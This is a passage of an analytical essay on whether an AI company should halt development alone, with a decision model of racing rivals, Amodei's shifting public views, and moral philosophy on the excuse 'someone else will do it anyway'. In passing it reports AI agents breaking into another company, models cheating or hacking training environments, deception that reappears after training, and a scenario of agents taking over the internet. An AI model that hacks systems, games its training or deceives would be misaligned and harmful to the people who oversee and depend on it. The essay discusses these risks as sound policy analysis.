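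It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Break-ins by AI models had already alarmed the industry that summer, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" two days before the resignation, Axios reports. The evaluators were also a small concession compared with a halt. Trump rejected a slowdown within the week, so the episode gives more reason to expect talk from rivals than action from governments.

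A costly halt also proves only that a company is sincere, not that it is right, and a government could respect the sacrifice and still think it foolish. This came up on LessWrong when a writer posted a fictional news story in which Anthropic pauses its training and five governments quickly issue a joint statement. The story isn't evidence of what real governments would do, but its readers raised useful objections. One was that the fictional Anthropic gives only a vague reason, that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate", and leaves everyone wondering why it stopped. OpenAI's board made much the same mistake in 2023, when it dismissed Altman without properly explaining why and had to take him back within days.

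Another reader described a more convincing pause. The company would try every repair it could think of, have outside testers confirm that its model was dangerous and that known methods could not fix it, show rivals the results, and then ask Congress to stop everyone. The story's author agreed that the pause needed a better explanation, and claimed only that it would be a major event, not that it would succeed. If these readers are right, a lone halt works best as a signal when the company can show others evidence of the danger, so the case for halting alone depends heavily on having that evidence.

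The effect of a halt also depends on which company halts. If a struggling company closed, people would assume it was making excuses for losing. Even a leading company's halt could backfire. A commenter on the shutdown essay imagined a rival's less honest chief executive citing the shutdown as proof of how powerful AI has become, then asking people to invest in the rival because it has a new safety technique.

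### What the halting company would lose

The best reply to all this is that a company that stops loses its influence, research and staff to less careful rivals. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander applied this reasoning to campaigns to shame AI companies. He argued that such campaigns do most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame, and that if those companies slow down, the lead goes to the ones just behind, who care less. Reichstadter, for example, chose Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter defended the choice, arguing that many of Anthropic's employees care about safety and that Amodei, who had warned of the danger himself, would look inconsistent if he were responsible for any action against the strike.

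The loss of research is partly avoidable. The shutdown essay suggests that a company could spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out, studying the models it already has and negotiating access to its rivals' models. Rivals might refuse that access. A company that only stopped developing more capable models could keep selling its existing ones, which would pay for research until customers left for something better. But a halt that leaves the business running costs the company less, so it is a weaker signal.

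Staff are a bigger problem. If a company halted and half its researchers went to OpenAI, the halt could speed OpenAI up. Commenters on the essay also worried that another company would take over the one that halted, or that the American government would demand its models and chips for national security. An individual who quits faces the same difficulty. One reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to employees to resign, was that the replacement would probably be nearly as good at research and care far less about the danger, so a worried employee should stay until many colleagues are ready to demand a pause together. Others on LessWrong doubt the assumption that good researchers are easy to replace, because small teams pursuing unpopular ideas have made many of the field's breakthroughs. If such people refused to work for anyone instead of changing employers, rivals could not simply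 continue their work.

These losses count heavily against a halt meant as a signal, because the company is left with them if nobody responds. They matter less if nobody can control the technology, because influence and research are then worth keeping only if they might lead to control before somebody builds the dangerous system. Someone who argues from consent can accept all these losses and still call for a halt. A company that agrees it should shut down in some circumstances, but not now, faces the shutdown essay's question of what those circumstances are and how anyone would know they had arrived.

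## When evidence could change the decision, and when it could not

To say when a company should shut down, we need to know which facts the decision depends on. The simple model below, developed for this reference, helps identify them. It has one developer, one rival and one decision. It leaves out time, so it can't be used to value delay, but it gives an exact condition under which no finding about the danger of AI would be a reason to stop.

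### The model

Score a catastrophe as 0 and safe AI as 1. If nobody builds the technology, the score is v, which might be 0.9 for someone who thinks that life without advanced AI is nearly as good as life with it. Three more numbers describe the race:

- r is the chance that the rival builds if the developer stops.
- b is the chance that the rival's AI, once built, is catastrophic.
- k is the developer's relative risk, so its own AI is catastrophic with chance kb.

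Suppose for now that only the first system matters, and that a developer who continues gets there first. Continuing is then worth

1 − kb.

If the developer stops, the rival builds with chance r and the result is safe with chance 1 − b. Otherwise nobody builds. Stopping is therefore worth

r(1 − b) + (1 − r)v.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of continuing:

(1 − r)(1 − v) + (r − k)b.

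The first part is the benefit of AI that the world might miss if the developer stopped, and it favours continuing as long as v is below 1. The second part concerns the chance of catastrophe, which is rb if the developer stops and kb if it continues, so which choice is more dangerous depends only on whether r is bigger than k.

If r is at least k, and below 1, continuing wins at every level of danger. If r is below k, the developer should stop once b exceeds

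(1 − r)(1 − v) / (k − r),

provided that this is below 1. Call it the break-even danger.

If a developer has four-fifths of its rival's risk (k = 0.8), v is 0.9, and there is a 60% chance that the rival would build, the break-even danger is 0.04 / 0.2, or 20%. At a danger of 5%, continuing scores 0.96 and stopping scores 0.93. At 50%, continuing scores 0.60 and stopping scores 0.66. If there is instead a 90% chance that the rival would build, there is no break-even danger. Continuing scores 0.02 higher than stopping when the danger is 10%, and 0.10 higher when it is 90%. Under these assumptions, a developer that learns AI is far more dangerous than it thought has a stronger reason to continue.

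The break-even danger for a developer with k = 0.8 varies a lot with the other two numbers:

| Chance that the rival builds | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 75% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 60% | None | 20% | 2% |
| 70% | None | 30% | 3% |
| 75% | None | 50% | 5% |
| 80% or more | None | None | None |

Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI will choose a low v if "nobody builds" means that nobody ever builds. In Bostrom's main example, people live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so v is about 0.03. If the risk is the same whoever builds (k = 1), the model gives his limit of 97%. "Nobody builds" can also mean that nobody builds yet. Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, so on this reading they could value its benefits as highly as Bostrom does and still choose a v close to 1.

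The table also shows how much the decision can depend on guesses about the rival. When v is 0.9, raising the chance that the rival builds from 60% to 80% means the developer never stops, instead of stopping at a danger of 20%.

### Overrating one's own care

A developer that is exactly as dangerous as its rival has a break-even danger of 1 − v, or 10% in the main example. This does not depend on r, so the developer should stop at the same level of danger whether the rival is 50% or 99% likely to build. A determined rival reduces how much good stopping does, but it can't make continuing the better choice unless the developer is also safer. The two options tie only if the rival is certain to build.

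So for no level of danger to change a developer's decision, the developer has to be confident about its own care as well as about the rival. Suppose two companies each believe that k is 0.8. They can't both be right, because if one has four-fifths of the other's risk, the other has a k of 1.25. If r and v are both 0.9, the company whose k is actually 1.25 thinks it should never stop, but it should stop once the danger from its rival's AI passes about 3%.

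A company that thinks its k is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.25 should use the average, 1.025, which makes its break-even danger 8%. Being evenly unsure which company is safer is therefore enough to make evidence about danger relevant again. This makes outside comparisons of Anthropic with its competitors more important than they look, because graders found only a small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

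So far k has stayed the same as the danger changed. That is reasonable if new evidence shows that the technology is proportionally more dangerous for everyone, but not if it shows that careful methods don't work. Suppose r is 0.9 and researchers find that the danger is 50%. With k at 0.8, continuing is still better, at 0.60 against 0.54 for stopping. If they also find that the developer's special precautions make no difference, k rises to 1 and stopping is better, at 0.54 against 0.50 for continuing.

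The rival might also read the research. If it found the results frightening, r would fall, and a developer that previously had no reason to stop might then have one. Evidence of danger can therefore change the decision by changing k or r, even when a change in b alone could not. People who say that no evidence of danger could change the decision are assuming that such evidence would not change k or r.

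### When both of them build

The model has so far been generous to the race argument, because it assumes that building first prevents the rival's catastrophe. Among American companies that looks wrong, since several of them sell frontier models at once. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to build whatever the developer does (r = 1), that its AI has a 30% chance of being catastrophic, and that the developer's has half that chance (k = 0.5). If the risks are independent, the chance that the world survives both systems is

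0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595.

If the developer stops, the chance is 0.70. Under the earlier assumption, it would have been 0.85 if the developer continued, so the whole case for continuing depended on preventing the rival's catastrophe.

Perhaps the developer's AI could still prevent it some of the time. Let p be the chance that the developer's AI, if it is itself safe, stops a catastrophe that the rival's AI would otherwise cause. Continuing wins if

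0.85 × (1 − 0.3(1 − p)) > 0.70,

which requires p to be above about 0.41. In general, p has to exceed k(1 − b) / (1 − kb). The developer might prevent the catastrophe directly, by defending against the rival's system, or indirectly, by setting an example that makes the rival more careful. The earlier example of a careful developer that must bring its rival's risk down from 20% to about 11% is the same calculation with different numbers.

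If k is 1, p would have to be above 1, which is impossible. So a company that is no safer than its rival can't justify adding a second dangerous system by promising to protect people from the first, at least if the risks are independent.

The required p falls as the danger rises, from nearly 50% when b is 1% to about 9% when b is 90%, because adding another system risks little when the world is very likely to lose everything anyway. This offers little reassurance, since a rival's AI that is very likely to escape control is probably also very hard to stop, and whatever made it so dangerous may well have made the developer's AI dangerous too.

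That last possibility is also why the assumption of independent risks may be wrong. Companies use similar methods and could fail for the same reason. At the extreme, the developer's AI would fail only when the rival's would have failed too. Continuing would then add no risk, and the probability of survival would be 0.70 either way, so any chance of preventing the rival's catastrophe would make continuing the better choice. This is a fair point in favour of continuing, but in half of the cases where the rival's AI failed, the developer's would have failed too and could not help.

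For a company choosing whether to stay in a crowded field, then, the most useful evidence concerns p. It would help to know whether one company's AI can defend people against another's, and how far competitors copy safety measures that matter. Without such evidence, a new estimate of b does little to settle the choice.

### What a finding is worth

In decision theory, evidence has no value for a choice if the same option would be best whatever the evidence showed. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard proposed measuring information by how much better it lets a decision-maker expect to do, not only by how much uncertainty it removes. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. The proof compares picking the best option after each possible result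 with picking one option for all of them. The first approach is at least as good because the decision-maker could always ignore the result. The two are equally good if the same option is best after every result.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and a perfect test could tell which. k is still 0.8 and v is still 0.9, and the chance that the rival builds is 60%. Without the test, the developer should stop, for an expected score of 0.795. With the test, it would continue if the danger was 5%, scoring 0.96, and stop if it was 50%, scoring 0.66, for an expected score of 0.81. The test therefore raises the expected score by 0.015. On a scale where 1 is the difference between safe AI and catastrophe, that is as good as removing a 1.5% chance of catastrophe from a world that otherwise gets safe AI.

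If there is a 90% chance that the rival builds, the developer continues after either test result. Its expected value is 0.78 with or without the test. The test cannot help the developer decide whether to build, however accurate it is.

A test is also worthless if it gives the same result in a safe world and a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody has created very powerful AI. A developer in such a world could be willing to stop and still never see a reason to. This is a serious weakness in stopping rules that require clear evidence of danger.

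Evidence can still guide how a developer builds when the choice to build is already settled. A developer that learns a training method makes models deceptive can lower the chance of catastrophe by using a different method, if one is available. Evidence can also guide when to release a model and how closely to monitor it. A developer that would build regardless therefore still has good reason to fund safety research, and its doing so isn't evidence that the research could ever make it stop.

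The calculation also shows that if no evidence about b could change such a developer's decision, it should investigate r and k instead. With the danger at 50%, k at 0.8 and v at 0.9, stopping becomes better once the chance that the rival builds falls below 75%. A government that justifies continuing by pointing to a race with China should badly want to know whether China would really continue, and should be willing to spend money and diplomatic effort to find out. It would be more suspicious for that government to show no interest in this question than to show no interest in the danger.

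### Whether it is a fault to be unmoved

A dominance argument is an argument that one option is better in every possible state of the world. This is a legitimate form of argument, and the patient who must have an operation can use it to choose between two surgeons. When r is at least k and the model's assumptions hold, continuing is likewise the better option in every state.

Moral constraints can also prevent evidence from changing a decision. A soldier who refuses on principle to shoot prisoners will refuse whether his side is winning or losing. People who would refuse to build a dangerous system whatever their rivals do may be mistaken, but the fact that they would refuse in every case doesn't by itself show that they are.

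Dominance arguments fail when the choice affects which state of the world comes about. In *On Fate*, Cicero discusses the argument that there is no point in calling a doctor, because if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call one, and if you are fated to die, you will die either way. But you might recover because you called. The race argument fails in the same way if the rival's decision depends on the developer's, because the model treats r as a fixed number.

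Motivated reasoning is a less respectable reason that evidence might not change the decision. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. The race argument is an unusually good justification for people who want to build AI, because it depends on what a foreign government or a competitor would do in a situation that has never arisen, which makes it hard to disprove. The argument may still be true, but sincere belief in it, even among intelligent people, is weaker evidence for it than usual.

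A related problem is escalating commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Barry Staw tested for this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had business students play a financial officer at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All of them then saw how that division had done over the following years and divided another $20 million between the two.

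Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it fail gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups, including students who saw the division fail but had not chosen it, gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Bad news had little effect on how much students put in unless it was about their own decision.

This was a classroom exercise with imaginary money, and heads of AI companies have far more at stake and far more advice. It is still relevant because a leader who founded a company on the belief that it should be at the frontier is in much the same position as the students who made the first choice. Staw's comparison also suggests a check: asking people who know the evidence but had no part in the original decision, such as a new director or an outside evaluator, whether they would make the same decision today.

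Escalation would be harder to detect just by watching how a company responds to danger. In the model, a developer with r above k has a stronger reason to continue when the danger rises, so a rational developer and one that can't admit a mistake may both continue after bad news. Their responses to other evidence should differ. The rational one would reconsider if it learned that its rival was likely to stop, or that its own precautions worked no better than anyone else's. A developer that accepted every report that a rival was determined to continue, but demanded proof of any sign of restraint, would look much more like Staw's students.

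### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei's change of view on slowing down is a good case to apply these ideas to, since he has explained himself repeatedly over more than three years. In 2023 he did not sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But a few weeks before that letter, Anthropic had said quite explicitly in its published views on safety that evidence could lead to a halt.

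Anthropic described a range of possible worlds. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely enough to align advanced AI, and in intermediate ones, alignment takes a large scientific effort. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to show the world that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe. If the situation were slightly less bleak, the company might instead help to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. It said it should always act on the assumption that it might be in one of these bad worlds, unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

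That August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how likely he thought each kind of world was. Amodei declined to give odds and said he was more interested in what could shift them. He named interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He could imagine concluding that alignment was very difficult if this research showed that getting rid of one problem tended to create another. Seeing a dangerous goal form "inside the X-ray" would really convince him that "we can't solve this".

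He also told Patel that models might begin to carry a serious risk within two or three years, at first mainly through misuse. He said that companies might then decide, alone or together, not to scale up as fast as possible, or governments might enforce such a limit, and that Anthropic supported this. So his September 2026 call to slow down was not a complete reversal, because he had expected that the time for it might come.

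For much of 2026, though, Amodei emphasised the obstacles. At Davos in January, while arguing against selling advanced chips to China, he said that slowing down was impossible because America's adversaries were developing the technology about as fast, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By June his position had shifted somewhat, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and asked for binding rules like those for aircraft. He thought AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, which could require harsher measures, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

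Both reasons Amodei gave in September were about danger. The first was that AI's growing part in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

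Taken at face value, the January argument should not have been affected by evidence like this. OpenAI's agents breaking into another company did not make Chinese companies build AI any more slowly. Yet he went from saying that a slowdown was impossible to asking for one. Evidence about danger changed his mind about speed, and he came to treat the rivalry with China as a constraint on how to slow down instead of a reason not to. Some of the difference may be in emphasis, because he still wants to keep chips from China so that democracies can go more slowly.

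It is less clear how much of the evidence was new to him. In February, he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In September, he called the exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and the title of the interview video says that he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Progress may have sped up over the summer, or he may have predicted the trend correctly but underestimated how it would feel to live through it. The incident is more likely to have surprised him than the pace of progress.

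None of this changed Amodei's view that Anthropic should keep building. In August the company had raised its assessment of the risk of its models getting out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express, and it kept training them. Amodei continued to warn that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge.

The model can explain this combination. If a rival is nearly certain to build, Anthropic is safer, and being first counts for a lot, news that AI is more dangerous doesn't favour stopping. It does favour taking more care, which lowers k, and Amodei wants to slow down in order to take more care. His explanation of why AI agents misbehave also fits. In Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he attributes it to training environments, included by mistake, that encouraged models to cheat or hack. A careful company can find and remove such mistakes if it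 has time. If he thought instead that the misbehaviour came from the basic methods that all the companies share, he would have to put k much closer to 1.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and this is the right point to challenge. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He and Amodei can agree about the incidents of 2026 and still disagree about whether Anthropic should be building, because they differ on how much its care can achieve in the time available.

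Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he decided 85 was closer. He thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He is probably about right about how little the wait slows development. According to Lifland, even a six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. So far, the evidence has changed Amodei's recommendations much more than Anthropic's pace.

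But a driver who stops in the fog is safe, and Amodei denies that the same is true of an AI developer who stops. Häggström's comparison includes no rival, which amounts to setting r at 0 in the model, where a developer with k at 0.8 should stop at a danger of 12.5%. To reach Amodei's conclusion, one has to imagine a second driver who will take the wheel, with the same passengers, as soon as the first lets go. The comparison conveys how reckless the situation is, but it can't settle who is right about stopping alone.

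It is hard to tell from outside whether Amodei's steadiness comes from a sound argument or from commitment to a company he founded. But a change in Anthropic's default assumption should worry his supporters. In 2023 the company was to act as if alignment might be unsolvable until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Under Amodei's November proviso, it keeps building unless it comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. If the evidence is inconclusive, the 2023 rule requires great caution, while the later one requires nothing in particular. He may think that three more years of research have supplied enough evidence to relax, but if so he should say what it is.

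His 2023 interview is a fairer way to judge him than the November proviso, because in it he describes actual results that would count against him. Suppose interpretability researchers found that, in every company's models, training out one kind of deception reliably produced another. By his own account, that would be a reason to think alignment was very difficult. It would also suggest that Anthropic's care made less difference than he had hoped. If the company then carried on as before and found a new reason for doing so, the charge of escalating commitment would be hard to rebut.

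## Whether "someone else will do it anyway" is a justification

One premise of the race argument is moral: a developer should stop only if stopping would make the outcome better. Even if the developer is right about every fact, including that its rival will build the same thing at the same time regardless, the conclusion that it may build the thing depends on this premise. Philosophers have debated the premise for half a century, mostly with examples from weapons laboratories, arms sales and supermarket shopping.

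### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example of this argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whether George joins or not, and that the man who would otherwise get the job would pursue the research with much more zeal.

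Someone who judges acts only by their results will tell George to accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thinks this conclusion is reached too quickly, and Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides his objection into two parts. The first is that judging only by results makes George as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself. The second concerns integrity, by which Williams means the connection between what people do and the commitments they have built their lives around. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment, but it would not really be one if he had to drop it whenever someone else's plans meant that dropping it would have better results.

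Williams's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He pairs George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Jim's host will free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim probably should shoot, but objects to the idea that this is obvious just because one death is fewer than twenty. So integrity doesn't forbid every act that a worse person would otherwise do, but the fact that a worse person would act in George's place doesn't settle what George should do.

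The argument from integrity also supports refusing only for people who already want to refuse. A chemist who had always hoped to make nerve gas would not compromise his integrity by taking the job, and he could easily use the keener rival as an excuse.

### Glover's bandits

Two years later, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover defended roughly the view that Williams had attacked. He still strongly criticized the excuse as people normally use it. He thought that if it worked, it would cover almost any evil act, since somebody is always willing to work as a contract killer or a police torturer.

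Glover begins with a related excuse, that one person's part in a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits arrive in a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Since each bowl holds a hundred beans, the villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for the victim to notice.

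Glover concludes that we should divide harm of this kind among the people who caused it instead of counting each person's share as zero. The bandits took 10,000 beans in all, a hundred each, so each did as much harm as if he had emptied one bowl.

This refutes "my part is too small" but barely addresses "someone else will do it". If a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose just as many beans when one bandit goes home.

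Glover doesn't think it helps to answer this justification with the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that an honest description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. If every chemist took a weapons job only when an equally good chemist would otherwise take it, the results would be no worse than if they all refused. Leaving out what others will do can lead to disaster, as it might if a country disarmed alone in a nuclear stand-off because it would be good if every country did.

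Glover argues that an exact replacement is rare once we count all the effects. A chemist who refuses on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will only complain about the lack of posts. The chemist who refuses can also campaign against the weapons without seeming hypocritical and look for more useful research. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these effects spirals and warns that nobody can predict where one will start.

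Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Many people would say that the chemist should refuse anyway, and Glover names their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like that, but he thinks it is easy to confuse admiring their character with agreeing about what they should do, and that they may keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot, Glover thinks a fine quality has too strong a hold on him. Glover would think much less of Jim for letting nineteen more people die because he had read an article about integrity.

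This reply is stronger for Jim than for George, because Jim's refusal would certainly lead to nineteen more deaths, while George's would only give the job to a man who might not be good at it.

Glover also considers whether his view would do harm if everybody held it, because people tend to reason in their own favour. He replies that a moral view can be correct even if its holders should sometimes keep it to themselves. A government that uses the excuse in public can't give this reply, because its rivals hear the excuse too and learn not to expect any restraint.

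### What people do together

In Case One of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we consider only each act's own effects, neither of them did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference alone.

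To decide whose acts belong to the set, he finds the smallest group of people such that the victim would have escaped the harm if they had all acted differently. In Case One, that group is X and Y. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not in the smallest group.

The rule doesn't condemn everyone who causes harm that would have happened anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him, so X is the only member of the group and "the real murderer". If Y had meant to kill the man anyway, both would be guilty.

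So it matters whether the person giving the excuse would have held back if the rival had. An arms maker that would sell its weapons whatever its competitors did is like one of the two gunmen, and its competitors' guilt does not reduce its own. One that sells only because others will, and does enough good by selling, is more plausibly like Y.

Suppose two rivals each sincerely say that they would stop if the other did. If either visibly stopped, the other would stop too, and the harm would not happen. Each therefore makes a difference, and "they will do it anyway" is false whichever of them says it. They may not know this about each other, which partly excuses them but also gives them a very good reason to find out.

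Parfit's rule works less well when the replacement would act only if the first person declined. If George accepts the job, the keener chemist in his story never gets it, so it is odd to say that this other chemist helps to harm the weapons' victims. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky raises the more basic question of why we should count an act among the causes of a harm if it makes no difference to that harm. As she points out, Parfit admitted in 1986 that his further principles did not cover the acts he had wanted to condemn.

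### A small chance of a large difference

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to manage without groups. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer, and this is true of every purchase that day. Customers who don't know the total have a 1 in 25 chance of shopping on such a day, and 25 chickens then depend on what each of them does. On average, a purchase costs

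1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

which is what it would cost if the butcher ordered the birds one at a time. More generally, if n people's acts together do an amount of harm B and an amount of good g, the expected effect of each act is (g − B)/n. That is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good, even though most of the acts change nothing.

Kagan then considers a shopper who has completely reliable information that other customers will buy exactly 66 chickens today. A 67th purchase will make no difference, and Kagan concedes that someone who judges acts by their results can't object to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. People who say "someone else will do it anyway" are in effect claiming to have equally reliable information about what others will do, and very few of them have it.

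Mark Budolfson argues against Kagan's answer and similar ones in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). As the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains his point, someone who knows that a supply chain has slack, for example, can be more confident that one purchase won't trigger a change than the average effect of a purchase would suggest. The objection is fair, but it makes the excuse depend on detailed knowledge of how the system works.

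Harms that build up in steps too small to feel pose a harder problem. Kagan adapts an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and no single switch makes a difference the victim can notice. Kagan replies that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. If we asked the victim after each switch whether he was in pain, he would answer no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change at some point, and anyone who flips a switch risks being the person who changes it.

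Nefsky replied the same year that Kagan's reasoning resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which it seems that removing one particular grain must turn the heap into something else. "In pain" may be vague in the way that "heap" is. If so, there may be no particular switch that does the serious harm, and therefore no small chance of a large harm for each torturer to weigh.

Nefsky doesn't conclude that the torturers are innocent, but she thinks it isn't enough to tell people they belong to a group. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) considers ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for men suffering from thirst. Someone who believes a single pint is useless is unlikely to change their mind when told that pouring it would be doing their part. And if showing solidarity were enough, they could hold up a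 supportive banner and keep the water. To answer the doubter, we have to show that the pint can help.

Her solution, which goes back to her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help to bring something about without making the difference. Roughly, pouring in a pint can help as long as the men might still go thirsty because too few people pour. Similarly, refusing to work on a weapon can help to prevent it as long as enough other people might refuse too. If it is already certain that they won't, refusing may still express something admirable, but it doesn't help to prevent the weapon.

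### Careers and arms sales

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill argued that a well-paid career, even one many people find morally doubtful, could do more good than working for a charity if you donate much of your salary. His argument compares what you would do in a job with what your replacement would have done. If you would help 100 people a year at a charity and the next-best applicant would have helped 95, you add only five by taking the job. If you become a banker, you likewise add little harm, since another banker would have made much the same deals. But if you give away half your salary, you add nearly the whole donation, because the other banker would probably have kept the money.

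MacAskill's argument about the banker relies on more than the claim that someone else would take the job. The banker must also do some good that the replacement would not have done, and without the donations the argument fails. MacAskill also became more cautious about harmful work. In 2017, he and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job that does serious direct harm, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

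Governments use the same excuse for selling arms, and Glover's example was British weapons for South Africa under apartheid. But competitors may not replace every sale. When one seller withdraws, the price tends to rise, which draws in other sellers but also puts off some buyers. Suppose a country withholds 100 tanks, and at the higher price its competitors sell 75 more while buyers do without the other 25. "Someone else will sell them" would be true of most of the tanks, but the reduction might still matter a great deal to people the tanks would have been used against.

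The excuse was largely true of arms sales to South Africa for a while. Britain ended most of its sales in 1964, and France took over much of the trade. In 1977 the United Nations Security Council banned all member states, including France, from selling arms to South Africa. Britain's earlier refusal may have had little to do with the ban, but it is awkward for a government to press for a ban on a trade it is defending.

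### Identical, worse and uncertain replacements

People say "someone else will do it anyway" in three different situations. In the first, the replacement would do exactly the same thing at the same time. Glover and Kagan would excuse the agent here, apart from any side effects. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, also supports excusing the agent. It argues that there is no point in trying to cooperate with people who are certain not to, and that the fault is theirs. Parfit would not excuse people who do the harm together, like the two gunmen. Someone who believes in absolute prohibitions would excuse nobody, and Williams would at least say that the existence of a replacement doesn't settle the matter.

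A court considered a similar question in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who helped shoot prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said his commander had told him to shoot or be killed with them. In 1997 the appeal judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled by three to two that such a threat could reduce his sentence but could not fully excuse him for killing innocent people. One of the dissenters, Antonio Cassese, thought it might excuse him if the prisoners would have died whatever he did, since his own death would then have saved nobody. Even Cassese relied on the threat to Erdemović's life as well as on the fact that others would have fired.

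If someone else will do it anyway and the outcome will be the same, that outcome gives the agent no reason to refuse, but no reason to act either. The only reason left to act is what the agent gets out of it, such as a salary or a share of the market. George's suffering children give him a respectable reason, and a much stronger one than merely wanting to be rich.

Other people argue that their replacement would do more harm. This is true in George's case, and an AI company makes the same argument when it says that a more careless company would build AI in its place. Someone who judges actions by their results would not only excuse these agents but tell them to act. Parfit would agree if the replacement had already made the harm unavoidable and the agent could reduce it. Williams would still allow George to refuse, and someone who believes in absolute prohibitions would require him to. The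 practical difficulty is that George must remain less useful to the laboratory than the other man would be for as long as he works there. Glover describes a chemist who takes the job planning to work slowly, but not slowly enough to be dismissed, and thinks this dishonesty may spread to the rest of the chemist's life.

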